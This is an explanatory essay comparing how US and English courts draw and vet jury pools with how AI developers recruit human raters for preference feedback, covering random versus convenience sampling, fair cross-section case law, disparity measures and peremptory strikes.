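# Jury Selection and Random Lotteries as Models for Choosing Lay AI Feedback Raters

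## What jurors and AI feedback raters are asked to do

A jury is a group of ordinary citizens who decide the facts of a court case under law that a judge explains. Courts in the United States find these citizens by lottery. A rater is a person, usually paid, who judges an AI system's outputs so that its developer can train it towards the outputs people judged better. Developers mostly find raters through online work platforms and data companies, which recruit people who are available or who have a skill the client wants. Because a developer cannot question everyone an AI system affects, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that it could borrow the methods used to select citizens' assemblies. These are panels of residents, usually chosen by lottery, who advise on public policy.

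### One juror and one rater

U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process* describes how US federal courts choose jurors. The court draws names at random, usually from the state's voter list, and sends each person a questionnaire to return within ten days. Those who qualify may then receive a summons. At the courthouse, a group of them goes to a courtroom for voir dire, in which the judge and the lawyers question them to find out who is suitable for the trial. The judge excuses some people because of their answers, and the lawyers may remove a certain number more without giving a reason. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Handbook for Trial Jurors Serving in the United States District Court* describes what the chosen jurors do next. They take an oath, hear the witnesses and the closing arguments, and receive the judge's instructions on the law. They then withdraw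 to deliberate until they reach a verdict, which must be unanimous in a criminal case.

A rater's route to the work is shorter than a juror's. Raters sign up with a platform such as Mechanical Turk or Upwork, or with a data company such as Scale AI, and receive the developer's instructions, which can run to many pages. They read a conversation with a model and two candidate replies, mark which reply they prefer and how strongly, and then move on to the next pair. In their early work, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that every rater had to lean one way. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the subject that developers normally reduce the mark to a single bit for training, with one reply labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected" in the dataset.

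Some raters never sign up at all. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two replies side by side and asked which they prefer.

### How the judgments train a model

Developers use these records in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method exists because nobody can write a formula for a kind tone or a clear explanation, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised November 2026) describes a procedure that starts with a language model that can already follow a user's request. Raters compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers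 more likely.

The fitting step usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The developer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. The best-fitting lead for A is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and training pushes the model towards answers like A. If the developer had recruited a different 100 raters, of whom only 40 preferred A, the lead would be ln(40/60), or about −0.41, and training would push the model towards answers like B. The calculation doesn't test which pool resembles the people who will use the system. Conitzer and colleagues object that fitting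 one reward model to a mixed group of raters already combines their preferences, in a way they call "rather intransparent or flawed". Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model, but they learn from the same comparisons and so also depend on who made them.

By 2026 models do much of the comparing themselves. Developers call this AI feedback, and it has spread in good part because it is cheaper. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the same course, estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and a model's costs less than one cent. An early and influential version is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, the "constitution", and the model criticises and revises its own answers in light of them, then trains on the revisions. Next, a model reads two answers together with a principle and picks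 the better one, and its picks replace the raters' choices in the steps above. Since late 2024 developers have also used rubrics, which are checklists for a single request. If the request is to suggest five artifacts for a museum exhibit, one item might be that the answer names exactly five. A model applies the rubric and often writes it too.

AI developers still use human raters. Lambert describes AI feedback as the default, but reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and that nobody outside them knows the exact mix of human and AI feedback. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, towards the values in its constitution, while Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, lists human annotation among the company's data sources. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human judgments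 are noisy but not very biased, whereas a model's are consistent but may repeat the same mistake throughout the data. Some research therefore sends the hard items to people and the rest to a model.

A lottery could choose people to help write the principles that a model uses to compare answers, as well as people to rate answers. A rater who compares two answers adds one record to a large dataset, but a person who helps write a principle influences every comparison the model makes with it.

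### Random samples and convenience samples

A random sample is a group picked by chance from a list, so that each person on the list has a known probability of selection. If a court draws 500 names from a list of 100,000 and gives every name an equal chance, that chance is 1 in 200. A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to reach or who volunteer. Nobody can calculate the chance that a given adult ends up rating answers for a data company, because it depends on whether she has heard of the work, has the time, finds the pay worthwhile and passes the company's screening.

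Knowing each person's chance of selection makes it possible to estimate sampling error and correct for unequal chances. Suppose 70% of the people on the list consider some answer harmful. In a random sample of 500, the share who say so will typically miss the true figure by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or two percentage points. If some people had double the chance of others, halving the weight of their answers corrects for it. Neither calculation works for volunteers, whose chances of selection are unknown. Whatever led them to volunteer may also skew their answers, and recruiting more of them, even 50,000, would not remove that bias.

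A random draw can still produce an unrepresentative group. People missing from the list have no chance of being chosen. A small draw can also miss a minority by chance, and a group that makes up 10% of the list will be absent from a random draw of 12 people about 28% of the time. If half the people drawn decline, those who remain have partly selected themselves.

### Three roles for a rater

Whether a developer needs a random sample of raters depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make this explicit, and distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

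Raters in the **extension** role stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The right answer is whatever the designers would have said, so the designers can overrule a rater whenever they disagree. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, says openly that "we are aligning to our preferences".

Raters who serve as a source of **evidence** know something the designers do not, either about the world, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or about the community, such as which words people find offensive. It is irrational for a designer to ignore good evidence of either kind.

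When raters serve as an **authority**, their judgment counts because of who they are. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when the developer would have decided otherwise. A lone rater has no such standing, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to accept their decisions.

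A hypothetical case shows how much the roles of juror and rater differ. A user asks how to go five days without food, and the model replies with a schedule and a one-line warning. The question is whether this reply is harmful.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People whose judgments match the designers' | Does this answer break company policy? | Someone has misread the designers |
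| Evidence about facts | Doctors, dietitians, people who have had an eating disorder | Given what you know, could this answer hurt someone? | At least one rater is probably wrong |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people with a good sense of what others think | Would most people consider this answer harmful? | Opinion is divided, which is worth knowing |
| Authority | A representative panel chosen by lot | Should the system be able to give this answer? | The panel has a dispute to settle, perhaps by majority vote |

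A lottery would be a mistake for extension, since a cross-section of the public will imitate the designers less well than people picked for the purpose. It is not much better for evidence about facts, because the raters need relevant knowledge. Coyne adds that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A developer would want several raters who have had an eating disorder, for example, even if a proportional draw would select very few. A random sample suits evidence about opinion for the same reason it suits a poll. It is nearly indispensable for authority, because nobody elected the raters and they have little else to base a claim on. Testing whether raters agree with one another makes sense for extension and evidence about facts, but for evidence about opinion and authority it penalises the differences that the developer was looking for.

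Some of these roles can be combined and others cannot. A developer cannot coherently select raters for agreeing with its staff and also present them as the public's representatives. The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine, and Coyne turns to juries on this point. The philosopher David Estlund holds that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. The comparison is limited, because a juror decides what happened and takes the law from the judge, whereas a panel that decides what an AI system may say about fasting is closer to making the law. A citizens' assembly seems a closer model for the panel's task.

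One objection to the authority role is that the developer writes the questions and pays the raters, so the raters can hardly have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies to supervise their own conduct, and that a developer could likewise create a panel and then let it work independently. That seems right in principle, but it depends on the developer's restraint, which no lottery can ensure. A company that advertises a representative panel and quietly drops the judgments it dislikes would keep control while appearing to share responsibility, a danger Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". A more mundane problem is that raters told to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told whose standard applies, may each settle on a different role, so the dataset mixes answers to different questions. Coyne advises choosing the role separately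 for each kind of judgment.

### Where the two jobs differ

Jury service is a duty. The U.S. Marshals Service describes the summons as a process "commanding the appearance" of the person it names. Jurors receive modest pay, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Payment* page lists as $50 a day, normally rising to $60 after ten days of service, plus travel. Raters apply for their work, do it for the pay and can stop, so a data company, unlike a court, gets only people who want the job on its terms.

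Raters also make far more judgments than jurors. A juror hears one case, often for days, and the handbook of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania tells jurors that they "have no concern beyond that case". They break their oath if they decide it based on how the verdict might affect other situations. A rater's choice, by contrast, is useful only because the reward model generalises from it to answers no person will ever read. Lambert describes a fairly small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for around six weeks; at the prices he quotes, that would buy roughly 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. One person may make thousands of them. Lambert lists as an open question whether this repetition changes a rater's preferences, which the usual methods treat as fixed and independent from one item to the next.

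Jurors also talk to each other. The foreperson must give each juror a fair chance to speak, and jurors should change their minds if the discussion persuades them, though none has to give up a view they still believe is correct. In the standard rating task, each rater works alone. When two raters disagree, neither learns the other's reasons, and a vote or the fitting of the reward model settles the disagreement. Choosing raters by lottery would change who does the rating but wouldn't add discussion, so a developer that wants a considered public view would have to arrange that separately.

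Finally, jurors' decisions carry more weight than raters' judgments. The judge may summarise the evidence, but the jurors reach their own conclusion, and their decision on the facts is usually final. Raters' judgments are data for a buyer, who expects to discard a good share of the early batches for poor quality. Raters may never find out whether their work was discarded.

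## How courts draw a jury pool and test whether it mirrors the community

Before 1968, most federal courts in the United States chose jurors from recommended names. Jury commissioners asked prominent local residents, known as "key men", to suggest men of intelligence and good character. In a 1967 survey, 60% of federal courts still relied mainly on this method. The clerk and a commissioner took turns putting names into a box and then drew from it at random, but the draw could only select people who had been recommended. A data company would have the same problem if it asked its best raters to recommend friends and then drew lots among those friends.

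The *Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968* replaced the key men with public lists. Its policy, which remains in the U.S. Code's *Juries; Trial by Jury*, entitles anyone with a right to a jury in federal court to one "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community". It also gives citizens the opportunity to be considered for service, obliges them to serve when summoned, and bars excluding them because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin or economic status.

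### The draw, step by step

Every federal district court must write a plan for finding jurors, and a panel of judges reviews it. The rules for these plans, in the U.S. Code (2009), leave officials few chances to decide who would make a good juror.

The court starts with a source list, normally of registered voters or people who voted. Its plan must add other sources where voter lists alone would not produce a fair cross-section. The *Public Notice* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes combining registered voters with licensed drivers who are adult citizens. A special provision lets the federal court in Massachusetts use a list of residents.

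Names from the source list go into the master jury wheel, once a real drum and now usually a computer file. The wheel must hold at least half a percent of the names on the source list, so a district with two million names needs 10,000. A court may use a smaller number if that would be cumbersome, but never fewer than 1,000. Each county must have roughly its proportional share. The court must empty and refill the wheel at least every four years, so a wheel due for refilling may contain nobody younger than about 22.

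When the court needs jurors, the clerk draws names at random from the master wheel and posts each person a qualification form. A person qualifies unless one of five things is true:

- They are not a US citizen aged 18 or over who has lived in the district for a year.
- They cannot read, write and understand English well enough to fill in the form.
- They cannot speak English.
- A mental or physical infirmity prevents them from serving satisfactorily.
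- They face a charge for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or have a conviction for one and have not had their civil rights restored.

The judge or clerk decides whether a person is qualified based on the form and other reliable evidence, not on an impression of the person's character. The law bars active members of the armed forces, police officers, firefighters and working public officials from serving, even if they are qualified. A district's plan may also excuse certain groups on request, if serving would cause them undue hardship.

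Everyone who remains goes into a second wheel, the qualified jury wheel. The clerk draws names from it at random and sends summonses. Someone who can show "undue hardship or extreme inconvenience" may ask to be excused, but the excuse is usually temporary, because the court must summon them again or, if its plan allows, return their name to the wheel. A person who ignores the summons without good cause risks a fine of up to $1,000, three days in jail, community service or a combination of these. The same penalties apply to anyone who lies on the form to avoid or secure jury service.

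Random selection also applies when a court runs short of jurors. Under the older law, the marshal could call in bystanders, but now the marshal must summon extra people at random from the same kinds of lists. A defendant, a prosecutor or a party to a civil case can challenge the selection procedure, using the clerk's testimony and the court's records to show that officials substantially failed to follow the law. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable power to inspect how the company found its raters.

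England uses a simpler system, in which a central office, the Jury Central Summoning Bureau, draws names at random from the electoral register. Jurors must be between 18 and 75 and have lived in the United Kingdom for at least five years since the age of 13. They need not be British, because some Commonwealth and Irish citizens are on the register. Since 2004 police officers, lawyers and judges have had to serve, whereas US federal law keeps police officers off juries. English courts rely more on the random draw than US courts do, and do less to check whether the result mirrors the community. In *R v Ford* in 1989, the Court of Appeal held that a judge has no power to alter a jury's make-up to ensure it is multiracial. Both countries depend on lists that people join by registering, so both tend to miss people who move often.

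### Following 1,000 names

A random draw gives everyone in the wheel the same chance of being sent a letter, but some of the people drawn don't receive it, don't answer it or can't serve. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2023), in *Performance Measures for Jury Operations*, measured these losses for the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit organisation that advises US state courts. They collected 1,240 responses from jury managers and court administrators in 45 states, the District of Columbia and two territories. Some state courts send the questionnaire and the summons together, while others send them separately, as federal courts normally do. The table applies the averages for these two-step courts, from the latest year they reported, to 1,000 names, assuming that the court eventually summons everyone who qualifies.

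| What happens | Questionnaire stage (1,000 people) | Summons stage (480 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The post office returns the letter | 110 | 29 |
| The person does not reply or appear | 220 | 38 |
| The person does not qualify | 110 | 29 |
| The person is exempt | 80 | 24 |
| The court excuses the person for hardship | – | 38 |
| The person remains | 480 | 322 |

Courts also defer about 11% of summoned jurors to a later date, which the survey counts separately. Of the original 1,000 people, 322 are available. Courts that send one combined mailing get about 450, partly because there is no gap between two letters in which people can move away or change their minds. Federal courts can now use a combined mailing too.

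Courts lose more prospective jurors to non-response than to any other single cause. The National Center for State Courts reports that the average rate of non-response and failure to appear rose from 9% in 2007 to 14% in 2019 and 16% in 2022, and that it exceeds 33% in some courts. Federal courts may lose a smaller share this way. An older survey of 100 courts, described in *Targeting Noncompliant Jurors*, found that non-respondents averaged 11% of the pool in federal courts and more than 20% in state courts.

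Most of the 322 never decide a case. On average, state courts tell about a third of available jurors to stay home because a defendant has pleaded guilty or a trial has been postponed. Nearly a quarter of those who come never reach a courtroom, and more than half of those who reach one are surplus to the number the judge and lawyers need. Multiplying these averages leaves roughly 70 people who either join a jury or are removed during questioning. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett's *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts* (2023) reports 37.3 million summonses and 125,222 trials across all state courts in 2019, with an average of 10.2 sworn jurors per trial. That is about 34 sworn jurors for every 1,000 summonses.

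Some of these losses matter more than others. If a court cancels a trial and sends everyone home, it wastes their day, but the people it sends home are no different from those it would have kept. Non-response is more serious if some groups answer less often than others. Suppose a group makes up 100 of the 1,000 names. If 33% of everyone else ends up available but only 19% of this group does, the pool will contain 297 other people and 19 members of the group. The group's share falls from 10% to 6%, even though the draw was random and nobody turned anyone away because of their group.

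An expert in demographics and economics testified that in Kent County, Michigan, in the 1990s, social and economic conditions made African-American residents less likely than white residents to receive or return the juror questionnaire, and more likely to ask to be excused for hardship. *Eliminating Shadows and Ghosts*, a study of state courts' master jury lists, names non-response, undeliverable mail, disqualification and excusal as possible reasons why people of color are underrepresented. The one-year residence requirement also removes many students, the bar on people with felony convictions removes more people from heavily policed communities, and a juror fee of $50 a day is harder to live on for someone whose employer stops their wages.

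Courts cannot fix all juror nonresponse with penalties, because some summonses never arrive. RTI International's *High Juror Nonresponse Rates* describes a survey in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. More than a third of respondents said they had not received a summons, even though they had lived at the same address for over two years. Other people there suggested higher daily pay, bus vouchers, childcare and parking refunds, as well as fines.

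Merging more source lists can also introduce errors. If a court combines voter and driver records without noticing that "Robert Lee" and "Bob Lee" are the same man, he is twice as likely to be selected as someone listed once. If it keeps the records of families who have moved away, a group may seem adequately represented on the list even though summonses won't reach some of its members. The National Center for State Courts, in *Jury System Management*, therefore advises courts to use only as many lists as they need to include nearly everyone. It warns that duplicate and outdated records can hide underrepresentation in some states and create a false appearance of it in others.

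### The fair cross-section rule

The 1968 Act governs federal courts. For state criminal trials, the Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975) that the requirement comes from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees an impartial jury.

Louisiana officials could select a woman for jury service only if she had filed a written statement that she wished to serve. Women made up 53% of the people eligible for jury service in the district where Billy Taylor faced trial for aggravated kidnapping. Officials drew 1,800 people for jury service there in just under a year, and 12 of them were women. Taylor's venire, the group from which the court would choose his jury, had 175 people and no women. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Taylor could object to the exclusion of women even though he was a man, because his complaint was about how his own jury was drawn.

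The majority gave three reasons for wanting a cross-section. A jury uses the community's common sense to guard against an overzealous prosecutor or a biased judge, which it cannot do if it comes from only part of the community. The public is more likely to trust verdicts if everyone can take part. And jury service is a civic responsibility people should share. Louisiana argued that women had a distinctive role in society that jury duty would disrupt. The justices thought this might be true of some women, as it was of some men, but that convenience could not justify excusing all women.

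The majority also rejected the common argument that a missing group makes no difference unless its members think alike. They quoted an earlier decision in which the court accepted that women on juries do not act as a class, but pointed out that men don't either. That court concluded that "the two sexes are not fungible" and that a jury would lose something if either were excluded, even if nobody could measure the loss in a given case. On this view, a defendant need not prove that the absent jurors would have voted differently. A developer deciding whether to recruit an absent group of raters would probably want evidence that they would rate differently, because it needs to improve a model as well as satisfy the public.

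Louisiana's system was extreme, and the justices soon had to say how a less obvious case should be decided. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979) they set out a test with three parts. A defendant must show that:

1. the missing group is a "distinctive" group in the community;
2. its share of the venires is not fair and reasonable in relation to its share of the community; and
3. the shortfall results from "systematic exclusion", meaning that the way the court selects jurors causes it.

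If the defendant succeeds, the state can still win by showing that the rule responsible for the shortfall serves a significant state interest.

Missouri excused any woman from jury service if she asked. In Jackson County, where Duren faced a murder charge, a prominent paragraph in the jury questionnaire, headed "TO WOMEN", told them how to decline, and the summons gave them another chance. If a woman ignored the summons, officials assumed that she had declined. According to Duren's lawyers, women made up 54% of the county's adults, 26.7% of the 11,197 people the court summoned over eight months, and 14.5% of the 5,119 who came. By those totals, about 53% of the men summoned appeared, compared with 25% of the women.

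The case was convincing because it relied on counts of women at each stage. The original draw from the voter list appeared sound. The shortfall began at the questionnaire and grew at the summons, the stages where the county invited women to opt out. The federal court for the same area excused women only if they were caring for children, and nearly 40% of its jurors were women. An AI developer could similarly count who sees its recruitment notice, who applies, who passes the screening test and who is still rating a month later.

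### Measuring a gap

The underrepresentation was obvious without a formula when half the population supplied a seventh of the jurors. Smaller gaps are harder to judge, and lower courts have measured them in three ways, which the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010).

Take the group that makes up 10% of the community but only 6% of the jury pool. **Absolute disparity** is the difference between the two percentages:

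10% − 6% = 4 percentage points.

**Comparative disparity** divides that difference by the group's share of the community:

4 / 10 = 40%.

A member of the group is 40% less likely to be in the pool than they would be if it mirrored the community. Neither figure depends on the number of people in the pool. The **standard-deviation test** does, because it asks how likely a gap of this size would be by chance. If the group's share of the community is p, its share of the pool is q and the pool has n people, the gap in standard deviations is

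(p − q) / √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard deviation is the typical distance by which a random draw misses the true share. In a pool of 1,000 people, the standard deviation for a group that makes up 10% of the community is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A 4-point gap is then about 4.2 standard deviations, and fewer than one in 10,000 random draws would produce a shortfall that large. In a pool of 100, the standard deviation is 3 points, so the same gap is 1.3 standard deviations, and about 12% of random draws would include six or fewer members of the group.

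The measures can give very different impressions of the same pool, as the cases below show. The last case uses the figures from *Duren*, and the others are invented.

| Share of community | Share of pool | People in pool | Absolute disparity | Comparative disparity | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 1,000 | 4 points | 40% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 6% | 100 | 4 points | 40% | 1.3 |
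| 2% | 0% | 100 | 2 points | 100% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 100,000 | 0.5 points | 5% | 5.3 |
| 54% | 14.5% | 5,119 | 39.5 points | 73% | 57 |

When a small group is completely absent from the pool, absolute disparity makes the gap look trivial. Comparative disparity makes it look severe, even when the pool is so small that the absence could easily be chance. The standard-deviation test separates chance from other causes, but it doesn't identify the cause, and in a very large pool it will flag gaps too small to matter. The justices called each measure imperfect and observed that no court they knew of had decided such a case on standard deviations alone.

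A developer that knew enough about its raters could calculate all three figures, but would have trouble choosing the community to compare the raters with. A court uses the people eligible for jury service in one district. A chatbot may have users in a hundred countries and affect people who have never used it, so its developer has to decide whose views the raters should reflect before it can give p a value.

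### What Smith could not prove

Diapolis Smith, who is African-American, stood trial in Kent County in 1993 for a killing in a bar. His venire had between 60 and 100 people, at most three of them African-American, and the jury that convicted him was all white. African-Americans were 7.28% of the county's eligible population and 6% of the pool over the six months before the trial, an absolute disparity of 1.28 points and a comparative disparity of 18%. For the month of the trial, Smith's expert put the comparative disparity at 34.8%.

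Smith blamed the order in which the county assigned jurors. The county first supplied 12 local district courts, which handled lesser offences, and sent whoever was left to the Circuit Court, which tried felonies. Grand Rapids had about 37% of the county's population but 85% of its African-American residents. Smith argued that if the city's district court took many of these residents, too few would be left for felony trials. County officials believed this too, and reversed the order a month after the court chose his jury.

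The justices ruled against him unanimously, in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had argued Duren's side three decades earlier. Smith's theory implied that African-Americans were better represented in the Grand Rapids court's venires than in the Circuit Court's, but he had not shown this. After the county reversed the order, the comparative disparity fell only from 18% to 15.1%, and his own lawyer accepted that this was not a big change. Smith also listed other possible causes, including old addresses, the county's failure to pursue people who didn't reply, and its habit of excusing anyone who claimed hardship. The justices answered that none of their earlier decisions clearly established that a defendant could win by listing possible causes.

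That last answer is narrow because Smith had already lost in Michigan's highest court, and a federal court could free him only if that decision was contrary to clearly established law or applied it unreasonably. The justices explicitly left open whether social and economic causes can ever support a claim. They also declined Michigan's request to require an absolute disparity of more than 10 points. Smith's lawyers had pointed out that such a rule would let a county exclude every member of a group that made up less than a tenth of the population.

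Defendants find it hard, though, to win with a gap smaller than Duren's. Ginsburg's opinion cites a federal appeal in which an absolute disparity of 2.97 points and a comparative disparity of 61.1% were not enough. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but doubted that the text of the Sixth Amendment supports a right to a cross-section. He pointed out that when the states ratified the amendment in 1791, every state limited jury service to men and nearly all limited it to property owners or taxpayers.

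The law thus works best against a rule that excludes people, and poorly against the gradual losses shown in the table of 1,000 names. A court can comply with the Constitution even if its pool falls well short of mirroring the community, so the legal standard for juries would be a modest one for a developer to meet.

### Why the rule applies to the pool

Smith had no right to an African-American juror. The majority in *Taylor* said that juries need not "mirror the community" and that defendants "are not entitled to a jury of any particular composition". But courts must not systematically exclude distinctive groups from the lists, pools and venires.

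One reason is that random juries often leave out small groups by chance. If a group makes up 10% of the community, a random jury of 12 will have no members of it 28% of the time. For a group the size of Kent County's African-American population, the figure is 40%. If every jury had to include such a group, courts would have to throw out a large share of fairly drawn juries or reserve seats by race. The 12 seats would soon run out if juries also had to represent religion, age, income and occupation.

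Even a venire is hard to judge because it is small. If Smith's venire had been 60 people drawn at random from the eligible population, it would have contained three or fewer African-Americans about 36% of the time. With 100 people, the chance would have been about 6%. Looking at the pool over months makes it possible to tell chance from a fault in the system.

A fair pool still affects the juries drawn from it. If the 10% group's share of the pool falls to 6%, the proportion of random juries with none of its members rises from 28% to 48%. Over many trials, a representative pool gives each group its proper share of seats, but it doesn't guarantee any single defendant a representative jury. Similarly, three raters judging one AI answer can't represent a country, but the thousands of raters behind a whole dataset might, provided the answers are assigned to them at random.

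### Whether the pool changes verdicts

Whether the jury pool mirrors the community would matter less if its makeup didn't affect verdicts. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) tested for this effect with court records from Florida. It used day-to-day variation in who arrives for jury duty, because diverse places and white ones also differ in their crimes, police and lawyers, which would make comparing them misleading. Whether a defendant's trial falls on a day with no Black people in the venire is nearly random, so differences in verdicts between those days and others are probably due to the venire.

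They examined more than 700 felony trials, none of them death-penalty cases, in Sarasota and Lake counties between 2000 and 2010. Queen Mary University of London's *All white juries in parts of the US convict black defendants* explains that the lawyers typically chose six jurors and some alternates from a group of about 27, which the study calls the jury pool. The ABA Journal, in *Juries Pulled from All-White Jury Pools Convict Black Defendants More Often*, gives the conviction rates:

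| Group of about 27 | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

The gap in the first row is 15 points, and the economists estimate it at 16. The gap disappears when the group includes at least one Black person. Black defendants were then convicted less often and white defendants more often, so the Black members were not simply making juries more lenient.

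The effect is surprisingly large for so small a change, especially as many of the Black people in these jury pools never joined the jury. The pool had at least one Black member in 64% of cases, but only 28% of trials had a Black juror. The economists' explanation is that each side can remove only a limited number of people without giving a reason. A prosecutor who uses one of these removals on a Black member of the pool cannot use it on somebody else with similar views, who may then end up on the jury.

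The design is strong, but researchers cannot tell from the records which verdicts were correct, and two Florida counties may not resemble the rest of the country. Changing a rater pool would also be unlikely to have an effect this large. A criminal jury normally has to agree, so one person can block a conviction or change the discussion. But when a developer fits a reward model to separate judgments, one of 27 raters sharing the work equally supplies less than 4% of the data.

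## Voir dire: questioning and removing jurors for bias

A court draws a venire at random, but the judge and the lawyers then remove some of its members during voir dire. A challenge for cause needs a reason that the judge accepts. A peremptory challenge, or strike, normally needs no reason, but each side has only a few. Both are meant to keep out people who would not judge the case fairly, but they can also make the jury less like a random sample.

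### Who asks the questions and who has to leave

Under *18 USC Appendix Rule 24*, published on OpenJurist, federal judges may question prospective jurors themselves or let the lawyers do it. A judge who asks the questions must let the lawyers ask or submit further questions that the judge considers proper. Most federal judges ask most of the questions themselves, while in many state courts the lawyers ask most of them.

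The judge must remove anyone who cannot be impartial, such as someone who is related to the defendant, has money at stake in the outcome, or has already decided the case. A looser connection is often not enough to remove a juror. For example, someone whose brother is a police officer may serve at a trial where police officers testify, if the judge believes the juror can weigh their testimony fairly.

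Judges often rely on jurors' own opinion of their fairness. Zeisel and Diamond describe the usual routine in *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict*, their 1978 study of 12 criminal trials in the federal court for northern Illinois. The judge told the whole group about the case and asked some general questions, then asked people in the jury box about their jobs, their households and any links to the case. If someone had a link, the judge asked whether it would prevent a fair decision, and dismissed them only if they said yes. The judges removed 50 people for cause across the 12 trials, 17 of them in the trial of a local politician. In four trials they removed nobody.

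A person who admits to a bias may still stay after what lawyers call **rehabilitation**. Suppose a woman says she tends to believe the police. The judge asks whether she could set that aside and follow the law, she says she could, and the judge keeps her. But the question has an obvious right answer, and a judge is asking it in public. *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which former jurors described being torn between their convictions and their reluctance to tell a judge that they would not follow the law. Some gave dishonest answers as a result. In a 1987 experiment, Susan Jones had 116 local residents give their opinions on a questionnaire and then again to someone acting as a judge or a lawyer. Their answers changed almost twice as much with the judge as with the lawyer.

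Once the judge has ruled on the challenges for cause, the lawyers use their strikes. The number in a federal criminal trial depends on the possible sentence:

| Possible sentence | Prosecution | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | 20 |
| More than a year in prison | 6 | 10 |
| A year or less, or a fine | 3 | 3 |

These numbers largely determine how many people a court needs to call. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Judge Brady* page describes one judge's practice of calling 35 to 40 people to fill 12 seats and two places for alternates. Each side gets one extra strike for the alternates, so the lawyers can remove 18 people in total. If they use every strike, the court can lose only three people for cause from a group of 35, or eight from a group of 40.

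According to the legal scholar Ford, the standard defence of peremptory challenges is that they let each side remove people at the extremes whom the judge would have kept, which should leave a moderate jury that is open to both sides. The challenges also give lawyers some protection against jurors who hide a bias, and make it safer to ask blunt questions, because a lawyer can remove anyone who is offended.

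### Whether lawyers can tell who is biased

That defence depends on lawyers striking the right people. Courts rarely find out whether they do, because the people they remove leave before the trial. In each of the 12 trials, Zeisel and Diamond invited the people whom the lawyers had struck to stay as a shadow jury, and nearly 90% agreed. They sat in the front row, heard the same evidence as the real jurors and voted at the end. The lawyers handed in their strikes on paper so that the people they struck wouldn't know which side had removed them and vote against it out of resentment.

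Zeisel and Diamond then worked out how the first 12 people to pass the challenges for cause would have voted if neither side had used any strikes. They converted each set of votes into a probability of conviction using an older study of 225 trials, which had linked jurors' first votes to their final verdicts. For example, if 72% of a jury's first votes were for guilt, the chance of a conviction was just under 90%.

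The strikes made little difference in seven trials. In the other five, they reduced the chance of a conviction by at least 13 percentage points, and the real juries all acquitted. The table also lists a score for each side's strikes, from −100 for the worst possible use to +100 for the best. A score of 0 means the strikes left the balance of opinion unchanged.

| Charge | Chance of conviction without strikes | Chance with strikes | Prosecutor's score | Defence's score |
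|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft evasion | 41% | 23% | +23 | +46 |
| Buying a stolen television | 42% | 11% | −20 | +44 |
| Mail-order fraud | 55% | 42% | −61 | −11 |
| Delaying the mail | 17% | 2% | +62 | +36 |
| Extortion and tax evasion by a politician | 84% | 12% | −61 | +19 |

Over all 12 trials, prosecutors averaged −0.5 and defence lawyers +17. Scores varied widely between trials, from −61 to +62 for prosecutors and from −62 to +48 for the defence. At the politician's trial, the prosecutor mostly removed people who would have voted to convict. The shifts towards acquittal are also partly due to the rules, which gave the defence more strikes in most of the trials. The defence removed 54 people in total, and the prosecution removed 31.

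The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In ten trials the researchers knew how the real jury's first vote had split but not how each juror had voted, and in the other two they estimated the split too. They also chose trials that were expected to be short and whose lawyers would cooperate. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that strikes reliably leave a moderate jury. Whether strikes help or harm a defendant seems to depend a good deal on which side's lawyer happens to guess better.

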